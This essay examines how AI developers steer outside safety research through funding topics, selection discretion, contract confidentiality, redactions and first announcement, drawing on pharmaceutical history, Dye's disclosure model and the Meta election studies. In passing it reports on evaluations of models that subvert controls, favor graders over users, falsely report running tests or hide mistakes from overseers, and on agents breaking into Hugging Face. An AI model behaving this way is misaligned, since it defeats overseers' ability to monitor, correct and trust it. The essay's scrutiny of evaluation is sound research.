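OpenAI lists eight areas of interest for its $1,000 credits: alignment, fairness and representation, societal impact, potential for misuse, interaction between people and AI, economic impacts, how models generalize from one task to another, and models that combine text with images or sound. It gives sample questions for each. Some invite criticism, such as how people could misuse OpenAI's API. Others could come from a product team, such as which interface designs are most intuitive.

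None of the sample questions is about copyright, emotional dependence on chatbots, or whether AI companies keep their safety promises. However, "societal impact" is so broad that a determined applicant could probably fit most projects somewhere on the list.

A topic list can influence research even when the developer rejects no proposals. Suppose a psychologist has two ideas, one about emotional dependence on chatbots and one about whether ordinary users understand a model's explanations. The second closely matches one of OpenAI's questions, so the psychologist applies with that. The study of emotional dependence is never done, and because OpenAI never had to reject it, there is no record of it.

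Anthropic's AI for Science program has a narrower focus. At launch, Anthropic particularly wanted projects in biology and the life sciences, such as drug discovery and the analysis of genetic data. Researchers in other sciences can apply too, but Anthropic offers the credits for topics "we consider high priority", and one of its criteria is how valuable Claude would be to the project. That criterion makes sense for a program meant to speed up science, but it also means that recipients' papers will tend to show Claude in a good light, because Anthropic picked projects where it expected the model to help. Anyone who judged AI's value to biology from those papers alone would probably overestimate it.

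OpenAI gives outside evaluators a more detailed list of topics. *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document that the company published in September 2026, with four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. One area is OpenAI's safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and it must state its assumptions and any remaining risk. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence holds up, whether its staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether its training methods reward deception. Another area is the safeguards around the models. Assessors would test whether these withstand jailbreaks and stop a model from giving people dangerous new abilities in cybersecurity or biology.

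These are hard questions, and honest answers could embarrass OpenAI. But because OpenAI writes the safety case and the assessors check it, the assessors will find it easier to spot a weak argument than a risk that OpenAI left out. OpenAI seems to know this, since it also wants assessors to "identify risks we may have missed". Their ability to do that will depend on how much time they have and what they are allowed to examine.

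The first pilots are fairly narrow. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. They will examine whether training encourages such behavior, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.

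Apollo was already studying deceptive models before OpenAI invited it in, so OpenAI didn't have to assign it the topic. Apollo also reports unfavorable findings. Its earlier work with OpenAI showed that as one kind of training progresses, models can increasingly favor what a grader wants over what the user asked for. But an organization that specialized in the effects of chatbots on teenagers, for example, would have asked different questions.

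### Selection at the company's discretion

The official rules of the AI for Science program give Anthropic nearly complete control over who wins. The company chooses the researchers "in its sole discretion", decides how many credits they get, and can disqualify an application that raises any concern about compliance with the rules. Its decisions are final, and it can change or cancel the program at any time. Applicants agree not to make claims against Anthropic if it does.

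Most of this is ordinary legal language for a company that is giving something away, not a sign of bad intent. In the rules, Anthropic also promises to evaluate applications objectively and give the credits to the highest-scoring eligible ones. Its own team reviews the applications with help from subject experts, but nobody outside can check the result. Anthropic doesn't reply individually to applicants it turns down, because there are too many. A rejected researcher therefore can't tell whether the proposal was weak, the reviewers disliked the topic or the budget ran out. Advocates of a safe harbor have warned that this kind of discretion invites favoritism.

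Rejecting applicants without explanation may also affect the next round. Those applicants will look at who was accepted, and some will propose something similar. A reviewer's mild preference could then grow into a strong pattern without anyone intending it.

Usage rules can also influence which topics researchers choose. Anthropic doesn't exempt the researchers it selects from these rules for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. If too many of their prompts break the rules, the company takes its usual enforcement action. A cautious scientist might avoid such a project even if the reviewers would have welcomed it.

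### Methods and tools

A developer can also influence how outsiders do their research. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design evaluations of advanced models, and OpenAI hopes this advice will inform emerging standards. The playbook criticizes many earlier evaluations for treating models like chatbots. This is fair, since a test that asks a model one question at a time will miss much of what an agent can do.

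OpenAI's advice on evaluation can give it influence even when the advice is good. If its recommendations become the standard, an evaluator who prefers another method will have to explain why, and may find it harder to get funding or attention. This matters most if the standard method misses something. OpenAI has the most experience with its own models, but it also has an interest in which tests count as valid.

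OpenAI values outside assessors partly because they bring different methods, and it lets them use those methods in open-ended tests. In one case, though, it had assessors focus on confirming its claims. A company may do this for practical reasons, since checking a result takes less computing power than producing a new one. But assessors who only check the company's experiments can't learn what a different experiment would have shown.

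Credits also restrict methods, because OpenAI's credits pay only for OpenAI's models. A researcher who wants to compare them with a rival's models has to find other funding for the rival's. Drug companies have long avoided similar comparisons. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, which found that most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Such trials can show that a drug works without showing whether a competitor's drug works better.

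### The Superalignment Fast Grants

A 2023 OpenAI grant program combined all these kinds of influence. In July of that year, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

In December, OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship. OpenAI named the research directions it wanted, including weak-to-strong generalization, the study of whether a strong model can learn to do a task well from a weaker model's imperfect answers. On the same day,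 the Superalignment team published a paper on that question and released code that outsiders could build on.

Applications closed in February 2024. In May, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and Leike wrote publicly that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products." The company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike joined Anthropic later that month to work on much the same problems, including weak-to-strong generalization.

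OpenAI was paying outsiders to study a danger that its own future models might pose, so it would be hard to describe these grants as an attempt to avoid awkward subjects. But the team that set the agenda lasted less than a year, far less time than a doctorate takes. A student who had chosen a thesis topic with that team in mind lost the people at OpenAI who were most interested in it. The agenda survived, partly because another developer wanted it.

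### How funding can bias a field without corrupting anyone

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) describe how an industry funder can bias a whole field even if every researcher in it stays honest. The funder only has to support people whose methods already give the results it likes.

Their main example comes from heart medicine. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to judge drugs for irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to know whether the drugs kept patients alive, which took years to establish. Joel Morganroth and others, funded by drug companies, measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks. These researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their measure gradually became the usual one, even among researchers who took no industry money.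 A large trial later found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. They had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth had held the same views before the companies began to pay for his work. The companies didn't need to bribe anyone or suppress a paper. When Winkle, another cardiologist they funded, noticed potentially deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously, they canceled his contracts.

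Suppose 20 labs are testing AI models for a certain flaw. Ten use a method that finds it 60% of the time, and the other ten use one that finds it 20% of the time. If each lab does one study, 8 of the 20 studies find the flaw. A developer then gives the second group free access, so those labs can do more studies while the first group continues as before.

| Output of the second group | Total studies | Studies that find the flaw | Share |
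|---|---|---|---|
| One study per lab | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Three per lab | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Nine per lab | 100 | 24 | 24% |

The flaw now looks much rarer, even though nobody has changed a method or hidden a result and the number of studies that find it has tripled, from 8 to 24. The extra studies may help if the developer only wants to find and fix the flaw, but they do harm when someone judges the model's safety by tallying results in the literature. A reader who looked at each method's results separately would avoid this mistake, but would first have to notice that the method mattered.

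Holman and Bruner simulated a similar process with 20 researchers who choose between two treatments. One treatment succeeds 50% of the time and the other 45%, but each researcher's method makes the rates look somewhat higher or lower. The researchers run trials of whichever treatment they think is better, share results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. So they are rational, and funding doesn't affect how they interpret their data. An industrial sponsor pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method overstates the worse treatment's success rate by a large enough margin.

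Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies the method of someone already in the field. The chance of copying a particular researcher equals that researcher's share of all trials. In the AI example, half of all newcomers would copy the second group at first, three quarters once its output had tripled, and 90% once its output had grown ninefold. The share of studies that find the flaw would keep falling toward 20% as the first method disappeared.

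In the simulations, funding reduced the share of researchers who ended up using the better treatment, and more funding reduced it further. The effect disappeared when all researchers used the same method from the start, because the sponsor then had no differences in method to select for.

Holman and Bruner found that independent funding, the obvious remedy, can make the problem worse. An independent funder that supports the most productive researchers will favor those who are productive because industry already pays them. Suppose one applicant has published nine papers, six of them with a developer's help, and another has published four without such help. A funder that counts papers picks the first. In their simulations, independent funding helped if the funder ignored work done with industry money. In this example, the funder would then count three papers for the first applicant and four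 for the second, and pick the second.

A broker that chose AI researchers by their publication records could unknowingly reproduce the developer's preferences, because those records may include papers the developer sponsored. Ignoring the sponsored papers would be unpopular, and unfair to people who did good work with the access they had. A broker might instead reserve some places for researchers who use methods that developers have not supported.

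The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* treats the model as a counterexample to the idea that industry funding corrupts science by corrupting researchers. The model shows that funding can corrupt science without corrupting researchers, but not how often this happens. Whether it happens in AI depends on how much the developer's help matters. A $1,000 credit won't change what a rich lab publishes, though it might change what a poor one does. But researchers can't study an unreleased AI model at all without access, so the developer's choice of researchers determines which methods outsiders use on it.

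The direction of the bias is also uncertain. The drug companies wanted their products to look effective, while AI developers often want outsiders to find flaws before criminals do. If the developer in the example had tripled the output of the first group instead, half of all studies would have found the flaw.

### Evidence from other industries

Most research on industry's influence over research topics has been about health. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study by Fabbri and colleagues of research projects sponsored by the food industry. Of these projects, 40% examined lack of physical activity as a health risk, while 10% examined highly processed food. Lack of exercise is bad for people, so the individual studies may be sound, but someone who read only these studies might conclude that obesity has more to do with exercise than with food.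 The percentages don't show what the same scientists would have studied without the companies' funding.

Other industries show similar patterns. By late 2017 there were at least 36 studies of how corporate sponsorship affects research agendas. Nineteen compared the topics of sponsored research with those of other research and showed that industry tends to favor products and activities that companies can sell. Ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, who were generally aware that a sponsor could influence their priorities. The other seven used companies' internal documents and found deliberate strategies to promote topics that supported the companies' legal and political positions. These seven provide the best evidence of motive, but such documents seldom become public.

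*The Science for Profit Model*, an account of how corporations influence science, describes research that companies can fund without risk because its focus guarantees a harmless result, even if its methods are sound. Peer reviewers are unlikely to catch this, since they judge how well a study answers its question, not whether the researchers should have asked a different one.

*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some researchers found a bias toward private-sector needs in university research, while others found no significant one. It also points out a weakness in the earlier work on both sides, which relied on interviews, surveys or case studies. Scientists may not notice what influences them, particularly if a company's interests reach them through colleagues rather than a grant.

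### Which AI risks companies study

The closest evidence about AI comes from developers' own research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. An AI model identified the 1,178 that dealt with safety and reliability. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got credit for its share of the authors.

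The companies' safety work concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words related to eight areas they considered high-risk once people are using a model. These areas accounted for 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. Rates, calculated here from the published counts, are a fairer comparison than raw numbers because universities published more papers overall.

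| Area | Universities, papers per 1,000 | Companies, papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behavior | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as the universities did, which makes commercial sense because customers leave if a model keeps inventing facts. They wrote about misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customer, roughly a third as often as the universities did. Both findings fit the idea that companies study the problems that cost them money. But the companies were about as likely as the universities to write about persuasion and auditing, which one might expect them to avoid. Neither group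 had any papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

The method is also rough. A paper that uses a model to analyze financial reports counts under finance even if it has nothing to do with risk, and only 18% of the finance papers were about safety. Some of these universities have medical schools, which could explain much of the gap in medicine. A keyword search will miss papers that use different words. The copyright figures are based on only about five papers. Strauss and colleagues also work on a project that promotes disclosure by AI companies, so they had a reason to look for gaps.

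They found that the companies published fewer than half as many papers as the universities, but other researchers cited the companies' work about 50% more in total. Junior researchers who want people to read their work may well follow the companies' topics even without a grant or free credits. That is a less direct version of what happens to newcomers in Holman and Bruner's model.

This evidence gives some idea of what developers find interesting, though it doesn't show how they treat outside applicants. Reviewers probably bring the same interests to choosing among proposals. Those interests aren't purely commercial. Strauss and colleagues attribute the focus on alignment partly to a sincere belief that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe. A reviewer who believes that may turn down a study of biased hiring without intending to protect the company.

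### How to tell direction from avoidance

Developers are often right that they know which problems are urgent, because they see incidents before anyone else and know what the next model can do. OpenAI asked assessors to check whether its training rewards models for getting around restrictions, which may well reflect what it learned from its own security breaches in 2026. An outside committee might have spent the same months on a problem OpenAI had already solved.

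Every funder has priorities, so handing selection to a foundation or a public agency would replace one set of preferences with another. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, sought proposals on testing what models can do because it thought such tests were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". ESWI's *How governments influence public health research* describes a review of how government involvement can draw research away from normal academic practice.

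A researcher turned down by one foundation can take the same project to another, but only OpenAI can give researchers access to an unreleased OpenAI model. Foundations also don't usually fund research about themselves. A developer that knows about an urgent problem can describe it publicly and let someone else choose who works on it.

Outsiders could learn more about a developer's motives from the proposals it rejected. Suppose a company received 100 proposals on jailbreaks and accepted 20, and received 100 on emotional dependence and accepted 5. The dependence proposals may have been worse. An independent panel could check by scoring all 200 without knowing which had been accepted. If each topic had 30 excellent proposals, and the company had accepted 18 of them on jailbreaks but only 3 on dependence, quality could not explain the difference. The company might still have a good reason, such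 as having no staff to support the work, and that reason would be more convincing if the company had announced it before the applications came in.

A developer could publish such a list without much difficulty. Applicants could agree in advance to the release of a title and topic, and those worried about someone stealing their idea could ask to appear only in the totals. Anthropic's rules refer to the highest-scoring applications, so it presumably has scores to report. But the list would leave out everyone who never applied because their topic didn't seem welcome. A developer could correct for that by announcing that it will award a few places by lottery among competent, safe proposals on any topic. If the lottery winners studied very different things from the researchers the developer selected, or found flaws more often, the developer's choices would be the likely reason.

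The best evidence of a developer's motives would be whether it renews researchers' access after they report something unwelcome. A developer that wants useful direction should be glad to do so, but one that wants to avoid a subject will find reasons to refuse, as the drug companies did with Winkle. A single refusal proves little, because projects end for many reasons, but renewal rates over several years would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI will soon have to make such decisions, since Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks and Apollo's four months.

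## Control over when and how findings appear

A developer may have the right to read a researcher's report before it is published, remove material from it or block its publication. These rights matter most for research on early models and internal records, because people who have worked inside the company know many more of its secrets than researchers who spent $1,000 of credits on a public model.

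### Delay, redaction, veto and first announcement

Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model hides its mistakes from the people who oversee it. A developer with a right of delay can hold the report back for, say, 60 days. The public eventually gets the whole report, but perhaps after the model has gone on sale and journalists have turned to other stories. A developer with a right of redaction can remove passages, so readers learn that the model hides mistakes but not how often or in what circumstances. A developer with a veto can block the report entirely.

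A developer can leave the evaluator's report unchanged and publish its own account first, perhaps one that mentions "rare cases of inaccurate reporting". Many people will then have made up their minds before they see the evaluator's version.

These powers overlap. A delay with no end date works as a veto, and so does a right to redact the conclusion. Because the developer already knows the findings, any delay also lets it comment on them publicly before they are published. An evaluator that gets the developer to give up its veto may therefore have gained less than it seems.

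### OpenAI's 2025 contract terms

Contracts between developers and evaluators are usually private, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from several agreements with organizations that test models before release. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so other contracts may differ.

The excerpts let an evaluator use its work for research and academic publication, but not commercially. The evaluator must not reveal OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission. It must also submit the work to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before publishing or disclosing anything.

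The definition of confidential information makes these conditions stricter than they look. It covers OpenAI's technology, finances and customers, but also "Supplier Work Product", which is whatever the evaluator produces. An evaluator's findings are therefore OpenAI's confidential information as soon as they exist. The terms of the agreement are confidential too. An evaluator that wanted to warn readers that OpenAI had to approve its report might have needed OpenAI's permission to say so, at least until OpenAI made these excerpts public.

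Extra confidentiality rules for unreleased models cover their outputs and anything the evaluator discovers by using them. A model counts as unreleased if OpenAI hasn't released it by the date the evaluator wants to publish, and the definition includes individual versions and snapshots. For example, an evaluator might find in March that a checkpoint falsely reports having run a test. OpenAI then trains the behavior away and releases a corrected version in May. The checkpoint never becomes public, so the March finding stays confidential. Customers get a better model, but other developers don't learn that a similar training process could cause the same problem in their own models.

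Another excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, is less restrictive. Most information stops being confidential after two years, although trade secrets stay protected for as long as they are trade secrets. Researchers can include results from a generally available version in noncommercial publications without breaching confidentiality, but they need written approval for results from versions that never became generally available.

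The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's decision and don't limit its reasons for refusing. OpenAI states that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that it never makes payment depend on an assessment's results. It lists three reports published after such a review: METR's on GPT-5, Apollo's on the o1 model, and one on GPT-5 by Irregular, a security company. These reports show that OpenAI does give approval, but readers can't tell how often it refuses, because an evaluator bound by these terms could not announce a refusal. Readers also can't tell what evaluators left out of their drafts to avoid a refusal.

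### What a company gains when nobody knows a report exists

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the accounting scholar Ronald Dye explained why this kind of uncertainty is valuable. Dye studied managers who may or may not have received news about their company, and investors who can't tell whether they have. The argument applies equally to safety reports.

Suppose every safety report consists of a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and all scores are equally likely. A company can't falsify its score, but it can withhold the report. It wants the public to think its model is as safe as possible.

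If everyone knows that a report exists, a company can't hide a bad score by withholding the report. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the public might begin by assuming that a silent company has the average score, 0.5. Every company with a better score would then publish. The companies still silent would have scores between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too. This process, which economists call unraveling, repeats until only a company with the very worst score has nothing to gain from publishing.

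The unraveling stops early if some developers have no report. Suppose nine of 12 developers have one, and the three with the worst reports say nothing. The public can't tell the six silent developers apart. Three have no report, so the best guess about their models is 0.5. The other three have scores between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. The average for all six is 1/3, so the public will assume that score for any silent developer. A developer gains from publishing only if it scored above 1/3, so none has a reason to change course, and three of the nine reports stay hidden.

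The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let *p* be the chance that a report exists and *t* the score below which a company withholds it. Among all companies, a share 1 − *p* have no report and an expected score of 1/2. A share *pt* have a report and hide it, and their average score is *t*/2. The average for silent companies is therefore

[(1 − *p*) × 1/2 + *pt* × *t*/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

A company whose score is exactly *t* gains nothing either way, so this average must equal *t*. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is

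*t* = √(1 − *p*) ÷ [1 + √(1 − *p*)]

Because the scores are evenly spread, *t* is also the share of reports that companies withhold.

| Chance that a report exists | Share of reports withheld | Reports withheld per 100 developers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 21 |
| 75% | 33% | 25 |
| 90% | 24% | 22 |
| 99% | 9% | 9 |
| 100% | Almost none | Almost none |

As the last column shows, when the chance of a report rises from 50% to 90%, developers have nearly twice as many reports but hide about the same number. The public still learns more, because many more reports come out and the hidden ones are confined to the worst quarter. But evaluating more models does little to reduce the number of hidden reports until the public is nearly certain that a report exists.

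If an evaluator has the right to describe the limits on what it can publish, it can tell the public that it finished a report and the company blocked it, without revealing any secrets. The company can still block the report, but people will then assume the worst, so the company usually has more to gain by releasing it.

Companies also have honest reasons for withholding reports, which complicates the result. Suppose everyone knows that a report exists, but trade secrets would prevent publication of half of all reports, whatever their findings. The same formula applies, with blocked reports in place of missing ones. A company can then hide the worst 41% of the reports it could safely have published, because a claim of confidentiality sounds plausible. So an evaluator needs to be able to tell readers what kind of information a company withheld and whether the conclusions depended on it.

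Dye's argument also depends on people noticing when a company stays silent. Most people don't keep track of which models have had an outside evaluation, so a company can hide more from them.

### The agreements of late 2026

Evaluators who went to work inside OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 got better terms than the ones in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts. Transluce has editorial control over the report on its six-week pilot at OpenAI. OpenAI can read the report early and ask for redactions of intellectual property and other nonpublic information, but Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

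Transluce can also ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and what difference that made. These disclosures matter because a company can keep evidence out of a report by denying access to it, without redacting anything. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace, but pays Transluce nothing. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from a forum of AI evaluators.

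The agreement is much stricter about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one of these models, but it can't publish any results about them. If it discovers that one deceives OpenAI's own researchers, the public report can't include this, however serious the deception. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. Its members don't run the company day to day, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and the announced terms don't require it to tell anyone else what it reads.

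Apollo Research will publish two reports on its four months at OpenAI, one about training and one about testing, internal use and detection. Each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. This rule is sensible, but outsiders will struggle to enforce it because almost everything Apollo sees inside OpenAI is confidential, so OpenAI can usually cite confidentiality as its reason. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions may protect readers better, and Apollo calls OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of the pilot.

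Apollo also can't publish what it learns in discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks in May. Apollo can look for logs that confirm it. If there are none, Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

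Attestation makes sense because the engineer might have misremembered the dates or confused a test system with the real one. But asking for confirmation also tells the company what the evaluators have found. If only one engineer knew about the monitor, OpenAI's managers could easily work out who had talked.

A developer's access rules may prevent some conversations between evaluators and employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI has approved certain employees to talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors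 can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo was free to complain in public, and did so within weeks. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as the whole assessment. OpenAI called this a mischaracterization, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits on Apollo's access could prevent it from reaching a definitive finding.

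It is hard to judge this from outside, because the two organizations may have read an ambiguous agreement differently. Apollo had announced an assessment "throughout training, evaluations, and internal deployment", while OpenAI had promised access to "selected" models and checkpoints for the first stage. But the episode does show why a right to describe limits matters, since Apollo's complaint might itself have been confidential under the 2025 terms. It also shows that a developer can influence findings without editing a report, because a narrow scope can prevent researchers from making an unwelcome finding.

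OpenAI plans a different arrangement for METR, which will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts at a task.) OpenAI chose the run, but within it and the agreed access, METR would set its own priorities and be largely free to follow up on what it finds.

### What employees can tell evaluators

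Employees who talk with an evaluator have duties of confidentiality separate from the evaluator's contract. A dispute at OpenAI shortly before the pilots may have made some of them more cautious.

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI told CBS News that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

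The researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, published an open letter a week later. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) summarizes it from reports by TechCrunch and CNBC. All three denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and denied involvement in a leak to The Information about new models whose reasoning is harder to monitor. According to the letter, Korbak believed that OpenAI's policies and norms allowed him to communicate closely with outside evaluators. The company was still working out some of those policies because it was responding to an unprecedented incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni had checked with managers throughout and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

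In Wang's case, according to Wang, OpenAI's stated reason was access to an executive's email, which the company had granted for recruiting work. Wang had asked the IT department to remove the access, but it hadn't. After opening a sensitive email by mistake, Wang told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three after a thorough investigation found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an evaluator. An internal memo praised their contributions to safety and denied that the company was punishing them for raising concerns. All three had posted in September about safety or the pace of AI development. OpenAI has not disclosed what information they allegedly mishandled, and it didn't directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken.

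OpenAI and the researchers disagree about whether it enforced the kind of rule that any company with secrets needs or punished people for doing their jobs, and no outside review has tested either account. Whichever is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees, because people who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are still safe. According to the letter, former colleagues are already afraid to work as they used to. OpenAI could reduce that fear by explaining which rules the researchers broke and giving examples of what employees may share, without revealing the information itself.

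### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR's arrangement with Anthropic formally gives the evaluator more freedom. Anthropic said when it announced the arrangement in October 2026 that it could not veto METR's reports but could require narrow redactions. EconoTimes describes a right to remove certain sensitive findings. METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published three weeks later, shows how much a company can remove without a veto.

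The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

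METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It guessed that most of the speedup, perhaps 80%, came from AI.

Readers can't check much of this. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic's reason, which it also gave the British parliamentary committee, was that the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR's report also describes the company's power more broadly than Anthropic did, as a right to redact "any non-public information", which covers nearly everything an evaluator goes inside a company to see. The two descriptions may refer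 to different terms, since the work began two months before the October announcement.

METR used its right to describe the limits on what it could discuss. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and METR said its descriptions covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It also warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

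These descriptions rule out the worst possibility in Dye's model, that readers don't know anything is missing. But they can't replace the evidence, particularly because METR found that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers could have taken METR's word with little risk if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction, but other experts need to see evidence that experts can reasonably disagree about.

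The public estimate suggests how much interpretation matters. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, METR calculated that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before. When it included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Readers can weigh these explanations because METR was able to publish them, but they can't weigh the evidence that Anthropic removed.

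METR criticized Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Six months earlier, METR (2026) had judged that the corresponding part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its model, and METR objected to the small sample and to the coarseness and framing of the questions.

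A company that wanted only praise would probably have blocked these reviews if it could. Their release is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic's redactions were meant to protect secrets rather than its reputation. But the two aims are hard to separate completely, because evidence of very fast progress could both help rivals and alarm regulators.

Anthropic also had the advantage of describing its results first. The public version of its August risk report described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read and which gave Anthropic's central estimate as just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the real figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one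 of the indicators in the private version.

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best estimate. But "not yet by a factor of 2" suggests a figure well below 2, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public had only Anthropic's wording for about three months.

### The Meta election studies

Social media research provides a longer test of what happens when outside researchers control what they write but the company controls almost everything else. Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta agreed to let academics study how its platforms, Facebook and Instagram, affected politics. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team.

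The design included strong protections. Meta paid for the research but did not pay the academics. They registered their plans in advance, so nobody could drop an analysis unnoticed because of its result. The academic lead authors had the final say over the papers, and Meta could object only on legal or privacy grounds. But Meta's own researchers worked with the raw data, because the company would not share users' private information.

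In one experiment, a team led by Andrew Guess of Princeton replaced the algorithmic feed of some consenting users with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. Over three months around the election, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources than a control group that kept the algorithm. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. Other experiments that reduced reshared posts, or posts from like-minded sources, also found little effect on attitudes.

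When the first four papers came out in July 2023, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in a commentary that the findings added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarization. The experiments couldn't support a claim that broad. They changed individual users' feeds for three months, when most people had already heard a great deal about the election. They couldn't show how a whole country would have developed over ten years without the algorithm, because participants still lived among friends, journalists and politicians who used the ordinary feeds. Another of the four papers, less convenient for Meta, found that conservatives and liberals saw very different political news on Facebook, and that most of the news stories fact-checkers had rated false circulated among conservatives.

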